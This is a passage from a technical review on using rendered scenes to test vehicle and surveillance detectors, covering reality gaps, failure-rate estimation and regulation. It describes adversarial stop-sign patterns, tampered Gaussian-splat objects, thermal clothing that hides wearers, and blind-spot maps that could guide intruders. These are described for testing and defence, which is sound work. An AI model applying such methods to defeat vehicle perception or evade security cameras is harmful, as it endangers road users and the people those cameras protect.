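On the original path, UniAD lost 30% of its score and VAD 16%. Other reconstruction methods did worse, and UniAD scored only 0.107 with the weakest. The size of the reality gap therefore depends heavily on the software, and a gap measured in one simulator is weak evidence of the gap in another.

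Li and colleagues also estimate how far the camera can move before the images become unreliable. For each sideways distance δ, they calculate

ρ(δ) = average precision at distance δ / average precision on the original path

The researchers trust the images up to the distance at which ρ first falls below 0.9, which is 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. They also allow the car to turn by up to 10° from its recorded direction. In driving tests with four systems, 64% of the collisions that were the system's fault happened within these limits. The researchers report the others separately, since faulty images might have caused them. This filter is sensible, but ρ compares renders only with other renders. UniAD has already lost 30% of its score where ρ equals 1, so failures within the limits can still be false alarms.

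The simulated traffic can also cause false alarms. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the driving system's fault, usually because a replayed car hit the system's car from behind. When the other vehicles could brake, this happened in 9 runs.

*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) compared individual detections, which is closer to what a failure test needs. It reconstructed each scene from a car's front camera, rendered the view from the front-left camera, and checked whether a detector gave the same results on the renders as on that camera's real images. Agreement, measured as average precision, was 0.560 with plain Gaussian splatting and 0.785 with the paper's own method. Recall rose from 0.376 to 0.607, so even with the better method, many of the detections on real images did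 not recur in the renders. The paper's reconstructions also had visible flaws from extreme viewpoints such as a bird's-eye view, which a search for adversarial viewpoints would be likely to include.

Better images can also bring a driving system's behavior in simulation closer to its behavior on the road. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructed a real urban drive and found that Gaussian-splat images did this better than a standard simulator's images for a camera-based driving model. It tested only one driving scenario.

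Some failures can't appear in a simulation because their cause is missing from it. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) concerns roadside lidar detectors trained on a digital twin. On real scans, two thirds of the confident pedestrian boxes sat on street clutter that the twin didn't contain. Searching through the twin's settings could never have revealed these false detections.

### Synthetic and real weather

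Weather adds another source of error. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how well segmentation models, which label every pixel, coped with simple image filters and with real bad weather in the ACDC dataset. It did not test detectors. A correlation near 1 means that the models that did well with the filter also did well in the real condition.

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
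|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, and the snow filter worked well although its images don't look much like real snow. A tester therefore can't tell from a simulated weather effect's name or appearance how well it predicts real performance. The fog filter ignores distance, so its weak result doesn't show that the physical fog models used in other studies would also predict poorly. The correlations also don't measure the size of the losses. If every model lost 10 points with a filter and 30 in the real condition, the correlation would be perfect, but the filter would understate the loss by 20 points.

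*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) tested a more elaborate fog simulation, which uses estimated distances. Detectors trained on the simulated fog did marginally worse on real fog than a detector trained only in clear weather. The paper suggests that errors in the distance estimates may be partly to blame. This is only indirect evidence about whether failures in simulation predict real ones, because a fog simulation that is useless for training might still show which scenes a detector will fail on.

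### Test objects that change with the viewing angle

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone could also tamper with the test scene. A Gaussian-splat scene is made of soft blobs whose colour can change with the viewing direction, which lets the software reproduce reflections. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this feature to hide false appearances in a car.

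They rendered an ordinary 3D car from 210 directions and used the images to build a splat model. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 from overhead, and carried a stop sign in 20 from directly behind. The model's appearance therefore changed as the camera moved. YOLOv8 detected the car in 80 of the 110 normal views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. Someone inspecting the model only from the front or the side at ground level would have seen an ordinary car.

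The experiment did not measure how often YOLOv8 detects an unaltered car from overhead. YOLOv8 already missed the car in 27% of the normal views and might have missed it more often from above, so tampering may not explain all 78 failures. Even so, a tester who downloaded the altered car model could conclude that YOLOv8 cannot detect cars from above. Someone could also alter a model to make the car easier to detect from the angles that a test uses, which would let a weak detector pass.

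Hull and colleagues also changed the blobs' colours directly, without access to the images used to build the model. With full access to Faster R-CNN, they needed only 11 steps to make it label a car as a person with more than 70% confidence.

Testers can guard against this by photographing the object from the directions in which the detector fails and comparing the photographs with the model. They can also give each blob one fixed colour and render the scene again. If the failure disappears, it depended on the changing colours, though the cause could be an ordinary reflection rather than tampering.

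### Checking a simulated failure

The first check is whether a person can recognise the object in the failing image. If people can't recognise the bus either, because the fog is too thick or only a bumper is visible, the failure is little evidence of the detector's quality. If they can, the test was fair, but the detector might still not fail in the real world, because it may be reacting to a rendering flaw that people easily overlook. Meloni and colleagues saw no evident difference between their original and altered objects, yet the attacks lost much of their effect in Unity.

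The next check is to repeat the test in a second renderer with the same detector, object, pose and camera. The tester should also render an easy version of the scene, such as the bus upright in clear weather, to confirm that the detector works at all on the second renderer's images. A failure that occurs in only one renderer is probably a false alarm. One that occurs in both could still come from a shared error, such as the same inaccurate 3D model of the bus.

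The most convincing check is a matched sample of real images. It should include scenes that passed in simulation as well as scenes that failed, as in *3DB*, because photographing only the failures can't reveal real failures that the simulation missed. The sample also needs to be large enough to estimate how often simulated failures recur. If 17 of 20 recur in photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. For scenes that are impractical to stage, such as an overturned bus, the tester could photograph scale models, or collect pictures of real crashes and render the bus in the same pose as in each picture.

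## How would such a test work for autonomous vehicles?

A manufacturer can combine rendering, search and real photographs into one test of its detector. Suppose it runs a robotaxi at up to 35 mph in a city and wants to know whether the car will notice a bus standing across its lane in fog, rain or low sun. The test has seven steps:

1. Write down where, when and in what weather the car may drive.
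2. Set a realistic range for the weather, light, camera and pose of the bus.
3. Check that the detector finds the bus in easy conditions.
4. Sample the whole range broadly.
5. Search for the worst conditions within it.
6. Repeat some of the passes and failures with real objects.
7. Report the failures, how often they should occur on the road and how many recurred in reality.

### Setting the limits

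Engineers call the roads, speeds, light and weather in which a driving system should work its operational design domain. A failure outside that domain tells the manufacturer little, because the car shouldn't be driving there. For the robotaxi, the limits might look like this:

| Setting | Range to test | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 50 m or more | The car stops service in thicker fog |
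| Rain | Up to 50 mm/h | Heavier rain is rare in this city |
| Light | Noon to night, including low sun ahead | The car drives at all hours |
| Camera | Height within 5 cm and tilt within 2° of the design | Load, braking and imprecise mounting |
| Bus | Any yaw, with pitch and roll up to 9° | The steepest street has a 15% slope |

Overturned buses need a separate test.

How far away the car must detect an obstacle depends on how quickly it can stop. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v travels v² / 2a before stopping. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses 3.4 m/s² for ordinary safe braking and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest. At 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s, the braking distances are 36 m and 20 m. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 8 m first. The robotaxi therefore has to detect the bus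 by about 44 m to stop comfortably, and by about 28 m to stop in time with the hardest braking. Missing it at 80 m does no harm if the detector finds it soon afterwards.

To calculate the failure rate, the manufacturer also needs to know how much of its driving takes place in each condition. It can get this from weather records and its own cars' logs.

### Sampling before searching

The test starts with easy runs, which show an upright bus in daylight and clear air at several distances and angles. If the detector misses the bus in these runs, the 3D model or the renderer may be at fault, and testing in fog would waste time. The tester should repeat this check for each object and camera height. If the test includes painted buses, it also needs the benign detection rate in every weather condition.

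The tester next draws a broad sample of conditions, for example by Latin hypercube sampling, as in *ALLUDE*. Even if the detector passes all of 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate over the sampled conditions could still be about 0.3%.

A search method such as CMA-ES then starts from the runs in which the detector came closest to failing. It should average each candidate's score over several random arrangements of raindrops.

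A guided search for failures can take much less computing than random sampling. If the detector fails in one of every 10,000 combinations, random sampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A guided search might need a few hundred if the detector's confidence falls gradually as the scene gets closer to the failure. If confidence stays high and then suddenly collapses, the search has no gradual change to guide it and may do no better than random sampling.

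A search for failures can also exploit unrealistic scenes and flaws in the simulator. Limiting the settings helps with unrealistic scenes, and using a second renderer helps with simulator flaws. If engineers retrain the detector on failures from one renderer and then repeat the test there, the score may improve because the detector has learned that renderer's quirks. They should keep another renderer and some real photographs out of training and use them for testing.

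### From failures to a failure rate

Worst-case search shows that a failure exists, but the share of its runs that fail is a very poor guide to how often the car will fail on the road. The search is designed to favor settings where the detector does badly, which is why *SADA* recorded far more failures with its search than with random settings.

A broad sample can give such a rate, even if it includes far more fog than the road does. The correction is called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight equal to how common its condition is on the road divided by how common it is in the test:

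estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of condition x on the road, q(x) is its probability in the test, and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose the robotaxi spends 1% of its driving time in fog, but the tester uses fog in half of 1,000 runs. The detector fails in 100 of the 500 fog runs and 5 of the 500 clear ones.

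| Condition | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Clear | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 5 | 9.9 |

The weighted total is 11.9, so the estimated failure rate is 11.9 / 1,000, or 1.19%. Dividing the 105 failures by 1,000 runs without weighting them would give 10.5%, almost nine times too high. The weighting also changes which weather looks like the bigger problem. A run in fog is 20 times as likely to fail as one in clear weather, but clear weather accounts for 83% of the expected failures because the car drives in it much more often.

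That estimate depends heavily on only five clear-weather failures, so the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%. Running half the test in fog made the overall estimate less precise than sampling conditions at their natural rates would have. But it gave a good estimate for fog, since a natural sample of 1,000 runs would have included only about ten in fog. A tester who wants both estimates to be precise would need more clear runs.

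The correction has two other weaknesses. Errors in the weather records affect the estimate, which rises to 1.57% if fog really takes up 3% of driving time. Weighting also cannot make up for a condition that the test never includes. Runs from a worst-case search are therefore a poor basis for a failure rate, because the search soon concentrates on a small corner of the range and stops visiting the rest. The tester can, however, sample evenly around a worst case to see how wide the failing region is, and then estimate how often the car will encounter conditions in that region.

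### When does a missed frame matter?

A failure rate per image doesn't measure how often a car would crash, because the camera takes many images each second and a tracker links the detections into objects. The tracker typically starts following an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a longer run of misses, so it can keep following an object that the detector briefly loses.

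If the detector misses a bus in 60% of frames at random, the chance that it misses the bus in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, the chance is roughly one in a billion. But if it misses the bus in 98% of frames, the chance of six misses in a row is 89%. An attack that makes the detector fail in most frames can therefore still have no effect on the car.

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying patterns from three published attacks and filmed them beside a real road, from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often the targeted detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The rest of the driving system, including the tracker, planner and brakes, worked normally. Because the detection rates came from real footage,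 flaws in the simulator's images couldn't affect them.

The researchers made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At speeds where the car stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for every altered one. Yet the strongest attack's success rate averaged 71.2% over the nine bands.

That 71.2% is misleading because it comes from YOLOv2, which never detected even the ordinary sign beyond 20 m. With the same averaging, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

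The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's movement. Earlier methods had optimised the pattern for all sign sizes equally, but an approaching car's camera records more frames in which the sign is small. A sign of width L at distance D is s = fL / D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is around 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is around 80. The new attacks weighted the sizes in these proportions. They also ignored distances too short for the car to stop and concentrated on those just beyond.

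The table shows how often the car ran the redesigned signs. The original versions scored 0% in every case.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is about 70%, compared with 20% from matching the sizes alone and 28% from choosing the right distances alone. The dashes mark speeds that the researchers left out because the car didn't reliably stop for an ordinary sign. Getting the 10% figure required an extra change that made the pattern smoother.

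The original attacks were sometimes harmful, though. With other tracker settings and ordinary braking, the one on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% or 50% of runs at 35 mph. It never did so with the hardest braking, because the car could then wait until 20 m to brake, and the pattern hardly worked at that distance. Ordinary braking has to start at 36 m, where the pattern worked well. The car also hit a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt from an earlier study in 47% of runs, rising to 82% after the redesign. But the researchers give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these crashes may have been unrelated to the pattern.

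Deleting detections at random may also make the car look safer than it is. Real misses tend to cluster in consecutive frames, because those frames show nearly the same bus through nearly the same fog. A test of the robotaxi should therefore render each approach to the bus in full and record the distance at which the tracker starts to track the bus steadily. A run fails if that distance is too short for the car to stop.

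### Can another sensor catch the miss?

Many driving systems also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar doesn't depend on paint or daylight, so it might detect an object that the camera misses. *Agent-OBJ*, published in November 2026, tested this by attacking both YOLOv10x, a camera detector, and MambaFusion, which combines camera and lidar data.

The researchers used 50 moments from ten recorded drives. At each moment, they placed a generated pedestrian 5–15 m in front of the car and turned it to face each of four directions in turn. A language model proposed edits to the pedestrian, and the search kept only those that improved the attack. Each search had 800 detector calls. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector missed the pedestrian.

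| Pedestrian | Camera | Camera and lidar | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated figure | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Random edits | 14.1 | 35.0 | 13.9 |
| Search against the camera detector | 78.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Search against the camera-lidar detector | 15.0 | 87.0 | 13.7 |
| Search against both | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |

For ordinary figures, the detectors missed 5% and 20%, and both missed the same figure about 1% of the time, as expected by chance. With random edits, both missed 13.9% of figures, compared with the 4.9% expected by chance, and the second detector missed nearly every figure that the camera detector missed. Multiplying two detectors' failure rates in a safety argument could therefore greatly underestimate how often both miss strange-looking pedestrians, even when nobody is attacking the car.

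These results are also good evidence for guided search. With the same number of detector calls, it hid the pedestrian from both detectors in 64% of cases, compared with 13.9% for random edits. The language model accounted for only a little of this improvement, since a simple search that always took the best available edit reached 61.2%.

A search that only maximises failures will drift towards objects that cars will never encounter. Removing the part of the loss that kept the figure looking like a pedestrian raised the attack's success rate to 80.4%, but it also moved the figure's shape much further from those of real pedestrians.

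The 96% result for the camera-lidar detector may overstate the danger. The detector already missed one in five ordinary figures at close range, which suggests a problem with the generated figures or the simulated lidar. The scoring was also strict, because a 3D box counted only if its IoU with the true one exceeded 0.5. For a pedestrian 60 cm wide, a box 20 cm to one side falls to that limit, and a car would probably still brake for it. The attack did transfer to two other detectors, which each missed the figure in 54–66% of cases, but the researchers did not build a physical object or test tracking or braking.

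### Simulators that generate the street

Building every simulated street by hand is slow, so developers increasingly train simulators on recorded drives. Wayve, a British company that makes driving software, described one called GAIA-2 in 2025. It generates video for several cameras at once and takes the weather, the time of day and the camera positions as inputs. A developer can use a model like this to turn a sunny street into a wet one, or to see roughly what the cameras on a taller van would capture.

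This makes learned simulators attractive for broad sampling. Finding an exact limit with them is harder, because a request for "heavy fog" doesn't set the visibility in metres, and the generated street may differ from the requested one in ways that affect detection. For the robotaxi, a developer could use a learned simulator to find possible failures and a physics-based renderer to measure how thick the fog has to be before the detector fails.

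Conventional simulators also need checking. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* points out that a simulation's accuracy depends entirely on how the user configures and renders it, which makes products very hard to compare. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the point also applies to its own product. The company belongs to a working group at ASAM, a standards body, that is developing common measures of simulation quality.

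### What the rules require

ISO 21448, an international safety standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's sensors or software reach their limits, even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a detector that fails to detect a bus in fog. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they don't yet know about, and simulation is one way to do this.

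On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two legal texts, one of which is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

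The rules centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify its own fog densities.

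Simulation is one of three kinds of evidence, alongside track and real-road tests. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, but according to rFpro the regulation sets no accuracy threshold. The drafting papers give some idea of what credibility means. One June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. In an April note on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission accepts virtual tests for confirming a manufacturer's claims and expects them to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

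That condition matters for adversarial search because the search tends to move towards the edge of its allowed range. If the manufacturer has compared its rendered images with photographs only down to a visibility of 100 m, a failure at 60 m is a reason to take more photographs before relying on the result.

The European Union's approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, also include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. In January, the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, including how it might relate to future US rules. An October outlook from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies credibility and testing questions for a second phase of the international work.

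### Crashes in fog and glare

Regulators are already investigating failures of the kind this test looks for. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. In March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal, and moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). That analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

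NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and fails to warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave an alert about its cameras only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine original crashes. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

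Investigators can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes because they don't know how often FSD drove safely through similar fog or glare. But the crashes do show that the most serious outcome occurs when FSD both misses a vehicle and gives no warning, so a simulated test should record both failures. Missing the bus at 40 m is less dangerous if the car detected at 100 m that its view was poor and slowed down.

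### Reporting the result

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to state the visibility or fog density for each distance. The agency also requests Tesla's tests and simulations, and material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

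Detection distance is a good way to report the robotaxi test too, because engineers can compare it directly with stopping distance. These figures are invented, and assume a speed of 35 mph and a reaction time of half a second:

| Visibility | Distance at which the car reliably tracks the bus | Distance needed for ordinary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 m | 44 m |
| 150 m | 60 m | 44 m |
| 80 m | 46 m | 44 m |
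| 50 m | 30 m | 44 m |

When visibility is 80 m, the car has only 2 m to spare. At 50 m, it has to brake almost as hard as it can or approach at about 28 mph or less, so the manufacturer could lower the car's speed limit in fog or stop service sooner.

The report should also give the weighted failure rate with its margin of error, the benign detection rate and the number of runs. It should list the worst cases separately, with their exact settings, so that another team can re-render them. For the scenes repeated with real objects, it should state how many simulated failures recurred and how many simulated passes failed.

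## How would such a test work for surveillance cameras?

A surveillance camera usually stays in one place for years, so its operator can test it on the exact scene it watches. A camera above a warehouse yard always films the same walls, gates and trailers, while a robotaxi may meet a bus on any street in the city. But the camera's targets are harder to detect because it often sits high up, distant people cover only a few dozen pixels, and it has to work all night.

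Errors also have different consequences. A car may have only a second or two to notice a pedestrian, whereas an intruder may take a minute to cross a yard, and the system has to detect them only once, early enough for a guard to respond. False alarms add up because the camera runs continuously. A detector that checks five frames a second processes 432,000 frames a day. If one frame in 100,000 sets off a false alarm, one camera produces about four a day and a site with 200 cameras produces more than 800, too many for guards to take seriously. Fora Soft, a software vendor, points to a rule in Seattle that requires evidence before dispatch, so an unconfirmed alarm may bring no help.

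### From a virtual town to a known site

*OVVV* (Taylor, Chosak and Brewer, 2007) describes a surveillance test bed built on a commercial game engine. The test bed simulates several synchronised cameras, including fixed cameras, cameras that pan, tilt and zoom, and cameras that film in every direction. The computer or a human player controls the people and vehicles, so a tester could play an intruder. For every frame, the software records each target's centre, bounding box and exact outline. The tester can also add pixel noise, ghosting and lens distortion to the video.

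Later work modelled real sites. In *Learning Scene-Specific Pedestrian Detectors Without Real Data* (2015), Hattori, Boddeti and colleagues considered a newly installed camera that had not yet filmed anyone. They trained a detector for that one scene using the scene's geometry and a database of virtual pedestrians.

Lee, Weng and colleagues (2016) extended the idea in *Visual Compiler*. Their software takes one image of the site, the camera's settings and a rough layout, which it turns into flat ground, flat walls and boxes for obstacles. It then renders people everywhere someone could walk, facing all directions, with the right size, lens distortion and obstructions. A detector trained on these renderings outperformed general-purpose detectors of the time on real images. The 139 body models varied in sex, ethnicity and clothing colour, but all wore skin-tight clothes and only stood, walked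 or ran, so the training images included no one crawling.

### Mapping the blind areas

The same placement method can test a detector. Take an invented yard of 60 × 30 m with a camera 6 m up a pole:

1. Measure the camera's position, direction and lens, and model the ground, walls and obstacles.
2. Divide the ground into one-metre squares and render a person in each, in eight headings and four postures, at every hour of the day.
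3. Run the site's own detector at the confidence threshold it normally uses.
4. Record the share of renders in each square in which it finds the person.
5. Repeat a sample in rain, fog and snow, with different clothes and body shapes.
6. Ask real people to stand, crouch and lie in some of the squares.

The second step takes 1,800 × 8 × 4 × 24, or about 1.4 million, renders. At 26 frames a second, the speed of one recent weather simulator, this takes about 15 hours. The tester can therefore try every combination for one kind of weather and doesn't need a search. Varying the weather and clothing multiplies the number of combinations, so the fifth step needs sampling, with importance sampling if the operator wants an overall miss rate.

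The map should separate two causes of failure. If a trailer hides the person completely, only another camera or a different position will help. If the renderer shows that much of the person is visible and the detector still misses them, the problem is the detector or its threshold.

Size explains many of these misses. For a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 m tall has these heights in the image:

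| Distance from the pole | Standing | Lying with feet towards the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 88 pixels | 36 pixels |
| 40 m | 44 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 60 m | 29 pixels | 7 pixels |

Many detectors shrink a picture 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before processing it, which would leave about four pixels of the person lying at 40 m.

Blind squares are a problem mainly when they join up into a route, since a single one matters little if the squares around it are well covered. If the detector finds a person in square i with probability pᵢ, the chance that it misses them in every square along a route is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). Crossing 30 squares at 20% each gives a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed, but 40 squares at 1% each gives 67%. Finding the worst route is an ordinary shortest-path problem in which square i has length −ln(1 − pᵢ). The calculation assumes that misses are independent,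 but they tend to cluster, so the real chance of going unnoticed is probably higher.

### Weather, crowds and darkness

Foszner, Szczęsna and colleagues (2023), in *CrowdSim2*, tested four YOLO detectors on scenes from the Unity game engine, including a street, a park and an old town square. The detectors found people slightly better in sun than in rain, fog or snow. The smallest, YOLOv5s, did worst, with an average precision of about 0.19 in fog. All four did worse in more crowded scenes. Bad weather hurt car detection more than person detection. The researchers don't give the fog's visibility in metres, so the fog score is hard to interpret.

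*Development of a Realistic Crowd Simulation Environment for Fine-grained Validation* (2023) used the same simulator to compare software that tracks people, and found that weather and crowding changed the results. Its conclusion that simulated data can replace real data in many such tests goes too far, because real footage might rank the trackers differently, as it did with two of the vehicle detectors tested on the rendered Korean streets.

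Night needs its own simulation because darkness changes the noise as well as the brightness. If light releases an average of N electrons in a camera pixel, the count varies by about √N. That variation is 3% at 1,000 electrons and 32% at 10. Dividing the pixel values of a daytime image by 100 darkens it but leaves the noise at 3% instead of raising it to 32%.

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened unprocessed camera images with the correct noise. A strong detector had seemed almost unaffected by light level on real photographs, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test set were darker than 100 electrons per pixel. The researchers then darkened images of 500 well-lit people, each to a series of levels. The detector's mAP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and it found nobody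 below 3.5 electrons per pixel.

They also checked the method by comparing darkened images of people with images of similarly sized people in scenes that really were that dark. Most scores matched within the margin of error, though not at the strictest IoU thresholds. This is good evidence that the simulated failures also happen in real darkness. The exact limits won't carry over to a surveillance camera, because it has a different sensor and usually raises its gain at night. The images also showed ordinary scenes, many of them in traffic, rather than views from a camera on a pole.

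### People who crouch, crawl or lie down

Bosch, which makes security cameras, says professional intruders typically crawl or roll into an area rather than walk. Someone who has collapsed may also be lying down, so a detector that misses people in that position could miss someone who urgently needs help.

The best evidence on posture comes from drone footage. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) filmed real people standing, kneeling and lying face down, from 15 to 50 m up and 20 to 50 m to the side. Three small YOLOv5 detectors with standard training did much better on people standing than on people kneeling, and very badly on people lying down. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, in which about 85% of people are standing. The smallest detector also worked fairly well at low altitude but failed at high altitude.

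These drones looked down at angles of 17° to 68°. A camera 6 m up a pole covers the same range of angles for people within about 20 m, although they appear larger than in the drone images. For people farther away, the angle is shallower than any in the test.

Rendered people helped to fix the problem. Shen and colleagues rendered one virtual character in the three postures and added the images to a small set of real photographs of mannequins. With equal numbers of renders and photographs, the smallest detector's average precision on real people rose by about 30 points. When they left out the renders of the character lying down, detection of people lying down dropped sharply while the scores for standing and kneeling hardly changed, so the posture mattered and not just the number of images. But with too many renders and few real photographs, the two larger detectors got worse at finding people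 who stood or knelt, probably because they had learned the details of a single character in a desert.

### Clothing designed to hide the wearer

An intruder could also stay upright and wear something to defeat the detector. In *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a differentiable renderer to optimise letter-shaped logos on the clothes of three 3D body models. With the body turned up to 10° either way, an H-shaped logo made YOLOv2 miss the person in 88% of images and YOLOv3 in 74%, compared with 1% without a logo. The rates for a G-shaped logo were 67% and 41%.

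When the researchers turned the body further, the success rate against YOLOv2 fell steadily and reached zero by about 50°. On a body model that the search had not used, the rate averaged 40%. They tested only rendered images, and the camera was always level with the person. A logo like this would be of little use in a yard where the wearer keeps turning and the camera points down.

Thermal cameras seem well suited to darkness because they record heat rather than light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent detectors from recognising people in thermal images from any angle. They used 3D models of a body and a coat to design clothing that looks ordinary but disguises the wearer's heat pattern. Eight volunteers then wore real versions while turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from the camera. The table shows how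 often YOLOv9 missed them.

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Same materials, random layout | 27% | 23% |
| Optimised layout | 80% | 77% |

With both controls, we can attribute about 54 percentage points of the effect to the optimisation, which is better evidence than most of the painted-car studies provide. At 5 m, the clothing worked more than 77% of the time from every direction tested. It worked 78% of the time in sun and 75% in fog, but the researchers give no rate for ordinary clothing in fog.

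The clothing became much less effective beyond 8 m, although a camera with a longer lens might extend that range by making a distant person look larger. Crossing the arms cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 61%, and hot weather also weakened the effect. In the reported physical tests, the success rate fell to 19–50% against detectors that the search had not used. Designing the clothing against three detectors at once raised that range to 57–68%. Training on attacked images, the best defence tried, lowered the success rate in simulation by only 11 percentage points.

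"All sides" here means a circle around the wearer. Zhu and colleagues give no camera height, and their simulated backgrounds come from driving footage, so the clothing may work less well against a camera mounted on a pole. They tested standing and sitting wearers, but not wearers lying down.

For most sites, testing posture is more urgent than testing patterned clothing. Anyone can crawl without special materials or knowledge of the detector, whereas the clothing has to suit both the detector and the viewpoint. In *ALLUDE*, optimised patterns on clothes hid pedestrians in only one of ten set-ups.

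### Checking the map on site

Simulated failures are much easier to check with a surveillance camera than on a road. The operator can send a colleague to the squares where the detector failed in simulation, and to some where it succeeded, and see whether the real results match. Footage of the empty yard is the best place to find false alarms, because a 3D model will leave out things like a flapping tarpaulin. In the roadside lidar study, most false pedestrian detections were on clutter that the digital twin didn't contain.

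There is less published evidence for surveillance cameras than for vehicles. For vehicles, researchers have rebuilt recorded drives in simulation and measured how far detectors' scores drop on the renders. For surveillance, Zhu and colleagues tested clothing designed in simulation on real people in front of a fixed camera. But none of these surveillance studies used simulation to recreate scenes in which a detector had missed an ordinarily dressed person. They also didn't test whether missing a person led to a missed alarm, as the stop-sign study tested how missed detections affected braking.

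### Standards and law

The UK government's i-LIDS benchmark relied on recorded video. Its scenarios, listed in the Home Office's *i-LIDS user guide*, included abandoned baggage, areas that should stay empty, and thermal imaging. *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems* describes about 24 hours of footage for each event scenario, covering all expected weather and times of day. A condition that took up 1% of that footage would last about 14 minutes, so rendering is attractive for testing rare conditions.

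A newer international standard, IEC 62676-6, gives methods for measuring how well video analysis performs. IEC (2026) includes hidden targets, extreme weather and camera vibration among its levels of difficulty. The standard also covers "simulation of test scenes", which could mean actors staging an intrusion as well as software rendering one.

The law is less settled than the standard. Fora Soft reports that the EU AI Act's requirements for biometric systems will now apply from December 2027. A detector that finds people without identifying them might not count as biometric, so operators need to check how the Act classifies their system.

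### Who benefits from a map of blind spots?

An operator can use the map to move a camera, add a light or retrain the detector. An intruder can use it to choose a route, and so can someone who doesn't want cameras to follow them through a public square, who may have good reasons, such as attending a protest. The map can help all three, and whether one sees a blind spot as a flaw or as useful protection depends on what one thinks of the camera.

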